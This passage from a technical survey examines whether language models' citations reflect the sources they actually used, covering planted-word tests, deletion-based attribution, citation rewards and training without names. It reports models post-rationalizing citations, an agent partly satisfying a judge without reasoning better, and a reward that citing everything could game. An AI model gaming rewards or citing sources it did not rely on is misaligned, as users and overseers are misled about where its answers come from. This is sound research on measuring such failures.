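Rewarded responses also become training examples. After training has rewarded the answer "1963" a few hundred times, that answer may depend more on those rewards than on the news item, and it would start to look unsupported even though the news item documents it.

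Quote-Tuning suggests avoiding some of these problems by scoring a large batch of responses once, before training, and turning the scores into preference pairs. The index then has to match only one version of the model, and each reading of the index can serve many questions. But the scores cover only the responses the model gave before training, so they won't reflect any new ways it finds to game the penalty.

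### Rare but true facts

A support penalty would lower scores most for answers about facts that few pages state. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and any answer loses another point if the check fails to find support for it. A model has two answers, each with a 0.8 chance of being right. One is about a famous building, where the check fails to find support 30% of the time, and the other is about a small-town library, where it fails 80% of the time. Without the penalty, each answer has an expected score of 0.6. With it, the first has 0.3 and the second −0.2, so the model should stop answering the second question, although its answer is just as likely to be right.

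Requiring several supporting documents would make this worse. Many birthdays and dates of death appear in only one document, perhaps an obituary, which can be excellent evidence on its own. The requirement would also accept a misprint that had been widely copied.

A developer could remove much of the unfairness between famous and obscure subjects by comparing each answer with others about equally common facts, and penalizing only those with less support than is usual for their group. This would require a reliable estimate of how common each fact is, which is difficult to get when the search tends to miss the pages that state it.

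## Comparing attribution with citations

A page about a small-town library is hard to trace in a training set of billions of documents, but a search engine can find it and pass it to the model along with the question. If the model answers from the page and cites it, the user gets a source for the answer directly, without having to reconstruct one through attribution. This works only if the model used the page it cites.

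### How a model retrieves, answers and cites

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works in four steps.

1. A program splits a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, into passages of about 100 tokens and indexes them.
2. When a user asks a question, a search program looks for passages likely to contain the answer. It might fetch 30 with BM25, then use a slower and more accurate model to pick the best five.
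3. The program numbers these passages and puts them in the prompt with the question. Researchers call this supplied text the context.
4. The model writes an answer and adds the number of a passage after each statement.

Some systems write the whole answer before looking for a page to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a citation can't reflect how the model reached its answer. A citation that the model writes as it answers might, but isn't guaranteed to.

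### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model's statement depended on the cited document. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. The search returns one passage stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night life. A model could read the first passage, answer "Berlin" and cite it. But it could also answer from what it learned in training, then look for a passage that agrees and cite the same one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The user sees identical text in both cases. A reader could notice post-rationalization only if the model carelessly cited the night-life passage because it contains the word "Berlin".

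Conversely, an answer can depend on a document that doesn't support it, as when a model misreads a passage and answers incorrectly as a result.

Post-rationalization doesn't affect a user who only wants to know the capital, since the cited page supports the answer either way. But someone who takes the citation as evidence that the model answers from its sources could be misled later if the model's memory is out of date and its citation looks just as convincing. For a check on entitlement, post-rationalization is the same problem as Arthur's, because the model has the evidence available but bases its answer on something else.

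### Planting words to see if the citation moves

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to answer questions with citations. They gave it real search queries from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. A bare phrase isn't evidence for anything, so if the model now cited the altered document, they assumed it was matching words.

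The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the search had returned it but the model hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the original phrase reappeared in the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a missing control, a run with nothing planted. The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited. With the planted words, the model cited such a document somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without them, the rate was 100%, because these documents had been chosen from the answer's existing citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was between 11 and 20 percentage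 points.

For their main measure, they inserted four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

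They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the share of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage. The first three question sets use Wikipedia and the last uses web text.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
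| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the original model, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about seven points, so rewarding correct answers probably didn't make citations much more faithful. This makes sense, because an agent gets the same reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage. However, the agents had to answer from five fixed passages, and they may behave differently when they run their own searches.

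Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but the pooled count for the original model is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. A more serious problem is that a moved citation is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and they haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

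The test also doesn't measure whether the answer depended on a passage. Suppose the model took the answer from the article about Ledger, and the planted words then led it to cite the wrong passage. The test would count its original citation as post-rationalized, even though it was faithful. If the model had instead learned during pretraining who played the Joker and kept citing the article, its citation would pass despite being unfaithful. The rate therefore shows how easily shared wording attracts a citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

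### Removing a passage and measuring the change

The direct test is to delete the Connecticut Public item from the prompt and see whether the answer "1963" changes. This takes seconds, because the model's parameters stay the same. Measuring the effect of removing the same item from the training data would require retraining the model or using an influence estimate whose accuracy is in doubt. This ease of testing is the main practical advantage of retrieved documents over training documents.

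Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method. It has three steps.

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and delete a random selection of them. Compute the probability that the model gives to its original response without them. Repeat this with other random selections.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sources remain:

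$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't.

3. Use each weight *w*ᵢ as the score of its source.

The method only needs the probability of text the model has already written, so the model doesn't have to generate anything new. The fitting procedure favors formulas in which most weights are zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This also reduces the number of deletions needed. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the response.

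Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and two kinds of question answering, with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, it matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. One of their two measures was the linear datamodeling score, which researchers also use for training data attribution. The follow-up *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that researchers have used the same kind of linear formula to attribute behaviour to training examples.

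If the context has five passages, there are only 32 combinations, including the full set and the empty one, so an auditor can try them all instead of estimating.

Testing combinations also helps with redundancy. Suppose two retrieved pages both give 1963, and the model's probability for that year is 0.9 if either page is present and 0.3 if neither is. Deleting just one page changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test would give both pages a score of zero. The log-odds are 2.20 with at least one page and −0.85 with none. Averaged over all the combinations, each page raises them by 1.52, so the linear formula gives the two pages equal credit. A random half of the context leaves out both pages a quarter of the time, but with forty training pages, a random half of the training data would almost never leave out all of them.

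If the answer's probability barely changes whichever passages the auditor deletes, the answer probably came from training. In that case, no passage gets a high score, and an accurate answer would cite none. A deletion test therefore separates the two versions of the Germany example, which look the same to a reader.

### What can mislead a deletion test

Prompt instructions can make a model seem more dependent on its sources than it is. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models with a prompt that told them to use only the supplied facts, but supplied none. The models scored 0.035 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. With a more permissive prompt, they scored 0.299 on the same questions, so they knew many answers that the strict prompt had suppressed.

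Suppose an auditor deletes the news item under the strict prompt, and the model stops answering "1963". The model may have read the date in the item, or it may have known the date all along and treated the item as permission to give it. The auditor should therefore run the test with a permissive prompt. The auditor could also change the year in the item to 1957, because a model that then answers "1957" must have read it there. Wallat and colleagues list a similar condition for faithful citations, that if the relevant information in the cited document changes, so should the answer or the way the model reaches it.

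A response can also depend on a source that doesn't support it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The scores were right, but the instruction wasn't evidence for the response. Someone still has to read the text that the test identifies to judge whether it supports the response.

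Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used their scores to check answers. Nobody appears to have done this directly with influence scores for training data. They took 1,000 questions from each of two sets, gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for its answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model's probability of "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones much better than when it was given the full context. Some of the gain may have come from the shorter context. Comparing these sources with an equally short selection from an ordinary search would show how much the scores contributed.

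An auditor could apply the same procedure to a stated confidence by removing passages from the prompt and recording how the probability of "0.9" changes relative to "0.5". If the relative probability stays the same without the only page that gives the date, the stated confidence didn't depend on that evidence. The ContextCite experiments covered statements in responses, not confidence ratings, but this extension would need no new method.

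### Rewarding citations that pass the test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletion to choose citations and then to train a model. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and a set of cited sentences *E*, the reward is

$$\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

The reward for a citation is the sum of two measurements. The first is how far the log-probability of the statement falls when the cited sentences are removed. The second is how much it changes when only those sentences are kept, which resembles McCain's reverse test for basing. Suppose "1963" has a probability of 0.9 with the full context, 0.3 without the news item, and 0.85 with the news item alone. The first measurement is 1.10 and the second is −0.06, so the reward for citing the item is 1.04.

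A model could earn a high reward by citing everything, because the statement would keep its full probability given the cited text and lose all its support when that text is removed. Chuang and colleagues therefore rejected most citations longer than 384 tokens in total. They also had to balance the lengths of the training examples so that the model wouldn't simply learn to cite more.

They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations, sampled ten possible citations for each statement, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer the citations they had kept. The table gives the average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, a set of tasks with long documents. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how often a citation is relevant.

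| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 deletions | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 deletions | 68.9 |
| Starting model | 73.8 |
| Starting model, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| After training on the preferred citations | 77.9 |
| After training, best of ten citations | 79.1 |

GPT-4o scored the citations only on whether the cited text supports the statement. Rewarding dependence therefore improved citation correctness, which is encouraging. ContextCite looks for what caused a statement, and the cause isn't always good support, so its lower scores don't mean it failed.

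The reward can't help with the Germany example. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.98 with or without any of the passages, every possible citation has a reward of about zero. Chuang and colleagues' method can teach a model to identify the passage it used, but not to report that it used none.

Other researchers reward the reasoning that leads from the documents to the answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a search agent with a small extra reward whenever a judging model decided that the agent's reasoning made proper use of what it had just retrieved. On average across seven question sets, 70% of its reasoning steps passed, compared with 61% for an agent trained only for correct answers. Its accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 43.1% for the other agent.

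When Xu and colleagues applied the extra reward from the start of training, 77% of the steps passed, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They suspect that the agent was partly satisfying the judge without reasoning better. They balanced passing steps and accuracy better by training for correct answers first and phasing in the extra reward later.

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model list the documents it would use, reason only from those, and then answer. The rewards were based on the format, the answer, the choice of documents, and a judge's assessment of the reasoning. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of exactly correct answers rose from 35.8% to 53.1%, and its share of responses judged faithful rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. A half-billion-parameter version stayed near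 zero on both measures.

In both studies, "faithful" means that a judge found the written reasoning consistent with the documents. Neither result comes from deleting a document and checking whether the answer changed. A model that can answer without the documents could still pass by writing an argument consistent with the right passages. Quote-Tuning similarly rewarded quotation whether or not the quoted page had influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues also used the same judging procedure for training and evaluation, which probably favors the trained model.

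Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. That would take little compute and wouldn't require a judge, but it would mainly teach the model to ignore copied phrases. A deletion test is closer to what a developer wants, and SelfCite shows that it can be run during training.

### Models that cite their own training documents

A model could also name a training document without searching for it. Khalifa and colleagues tried this in 2024 with source-aware training, which adds an identifier to each document during further pretraining so that the model learns to associate facts with their sources. It worked on invented biographies in which each statement had a single source, but the biographies were all written in much the same way.

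In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on more realistic text. They continued the pretraining of two Qwen2.5 models on 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, with each document identified by its title. They then taught the models to cite titles in their answers and used a program to prevent them from writing any title that wasn't in the collection.

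In passive indexing, the title follows the text of the document. Active indexing adds exercises that another language model writes. Some are questions about the contents of a named document. Others are questions that draw on several documents, with answers that give the title after each fact. For the Beinecke, the first kind might be a question about what the Connecticut Public item reports on the library's opening, and the second might be a comparison of the openings of several Yale buildings, with a source for each. These exercises came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the length of the original documents.

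The table gives citation precision for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is the percentage of its citations that were correct.

| Question set | Type of document | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia articles | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| ELI5 | Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| RepliQA | Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

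Active indexing worked better, but more than two thirds of the citations were still wrong on nearly every set. Simply repeating the documents didn't help. On RepliQA, extra repetition raised the passive model's accuracy at naming a document from 27% to 75% when it was given the full text, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% when it was answering questions. The model had memorized which title follows which text without learning to use the titles in its answers.

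A larger collection may also make the task harder. The model's precision was 46.7% when it had to index only the RepliQA documents and 24.4% when it had to index the other collections as well, though the two runs may have differed in other ways, such as the number of exercises per document. A real training set has billions of documents, and writing exercises in the same proportion for 4 trillion tokens would add another 28 trillion tokens.

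Huang and colleagues scored the citations for correctness. On the two sets with long answers, a separate model judged whether the cited document supported the claim. On the other two, a citation was correct if its title matched that of the document the question was based on. They report no test of whether the answers depended on the cited documents.

Results on the invented documents still provide some indirect evidence of dependence. The facts in these documents appear nowhere else, so a right answer that the model couldn't have guessed must come from the document or from the exercises about it. But the citation can be wrong. For example, the model correctly answered that the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season took place on 19 May 2023, but it cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" when the date came from an invented document about amateur sports.

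For Wikipedia facts, a correct citation is weak evidence. The model had probably learned many of them in its original pretraining, and Wikipedia titles are easy to guess because they name the subject. Without any indexing, a fifth of its ASQA citations were correct. Guessing from titles doesn't explain all the correct citations, though, because precision on RepliQA was still 40% for the documents whose titles were least like the question and answer.

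At this scale, researchers could feasibly test whether answers depend on particular documents by leaving a few hundred out of the indexing stage, retraining, and checking which answers change.

### Models that store fewer facts

A different approach is to train a model that has little in its memory to rely on. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stands for the same name throughout a document, but the numbering restarts in the next one. The model can learn that a library opened in 1963, because dates stay in the text, but not that this library was the Beinecke. When a user asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages with placeholders, then restores the names in the answer.

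The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text with and without the names, using up to 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned both on each task. Without supporting passages, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had seen the names answered 33.8% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, while its counterpart answered 3.7%. A low score was almost inevitable because a question about where PERSON1 was born can't be answered without a passage about PERSON1.

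The results with retrieved passages are more informative. Each cell in the table gives the result for the standard model, then for the model trained without names. The task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true. In the last column, the models chose whether to search.

| Question set | Score with retrieved passages | Questions declined | Unsupported answers with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
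| Natural Questions | 35.7 → 44.9 | 11% → 19% | 21.5% → 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 → 63.4 | 10% → 17% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| FEVER | 79.6 → 84.2 | 13% → 20% | 14.9% → 8.6% |

The models without names also had better-calibrated token probabilities. With 20 billion training tokens, expected calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.076, and AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.806.

But the models still gave unsupported answers even though they had little memory to draw on, so removing stored facts doesn't stop a model from guessing. It's also unclear why the model without names still had an F1 score of 62.7, compared with 54.3 for the standard model, when the search failed to return the passage known to contain the answer. Perhaps other passages contained the answer, or some of the model's answers were good guesses.

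Cohen and colleagues' results show that the model depends on its context as a whole. They don't show that a particular answer depended on a particular passage, because the study didn't delete individual passages and measure the effect. It is also unclear how much general usefulness a model loses without stored facts. These models are tiny by current standards, and a large assistant without stored facts would need a search for almost every question about a named person or place.

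Hiding names could still be a useful test for ordinary models. An auditor could replace "Beinecke Library" with a placeholder in both the question and the news item. If the model still answers "1963", it can read the date from the item. Passing wouldn't prove that the model did this when the name was visible, but failing would be a clear warning that it may not have.

### How the approaches compare

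The table describes each approach as the published studies used it. Removal tests include both ContextCite and the measurement behind SelfCite's reward.

| Approach | What is checked | Who can check it | Cost per answer | Is dependence tested? | Answers that no document states | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data attribution | Which training examples influenced the answer | The developer, or anyone with an open model and enough computing power | A comparison with the whole training set, after a very expensive gradient pass | Yes, but only by an estimate | Can point to relevant procedures, such as a formula | Misses support that many pages share |
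| Retrieval with citations | Whether the cited page supports the answer | Any reader | One search and a longer prompt | No | The model may decline, or answer from memory and cite a similar page | The page is right, but the model didn't use it |
| Removal tests on retrieved text | Whether the answer changes without the passage | Anyone who can get the model's token probabilities | About 32 extra passes for ContextCite, or two per candidate citation for SelfCite | Yes, directly | No passage should get a high score | Strict prompts make the model look more dependent than it is |
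| Citing training documents from memory | Whether the named document supports the answer or matches its known source | Anyone with the documents | Almost nothing, after costly extra training | No | Untested | A plausible title for the wrong document |
| Hiding names in pretraining | Whether the model answers from supplied text | Anyone who can run the model | One search, plus hiding and restoring names | Only for the context as a whole | The model declines more often, but sometimes guesses | Unsupported answers despite having little stored knowledge |

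Khan and Bhuyan's study gives some idea of how often ordinary models decline to answer. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. The original Qwen model did so for 17% to 37% of questions, depending on the question set, and Search-R1 did so for up to 52%. Some of Search-R1's refusals may have been due to the unfamiliar format, since it would normally have run another search.

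### Which claims about honesty the evidence supports

Correct citations can support a developer's claim that a model "shows its sources". Readers can check this by opening the cited page, and for most purposes that is what they need. Citations aren't enough to support the stronger claim that the model "answers from its sources". A removal test can support that claim, but only for one answer to one prompt at a time. To make the claim about a product, the developer would have to run the test on a large sample of real questions and report how often the answer changed.

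Training without names supports the more general claim that a model rarely relies on stored facts about particular people and places, though so far the evidence covers only small models. It is too early to claim that a model can name the training document behind an answer, because most of the titles it gives are wrong. Readers could still treat those titles as suggestions to check, much like the matches from OLMoTrace.

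When a model answers without consulting any documents, none of these alternatives can show that its answer depends on something it learned from a particular text. Only training data attribution attempts this, and its results are currently only estimates.

The two kinds of evidence can also apply to the same answer. Suppose a model gives "1963" a probability of 0.9 with the Connecticut Public item in the prompt and 0.3 with no documents. The removal test shows that the item raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, and anyone can read the item to check whether it justifies the increase. The remaining 0.3 comes from training. It might reflect a partly memorized page about the library or a guess from the building's style, and finding out which would require attribution.
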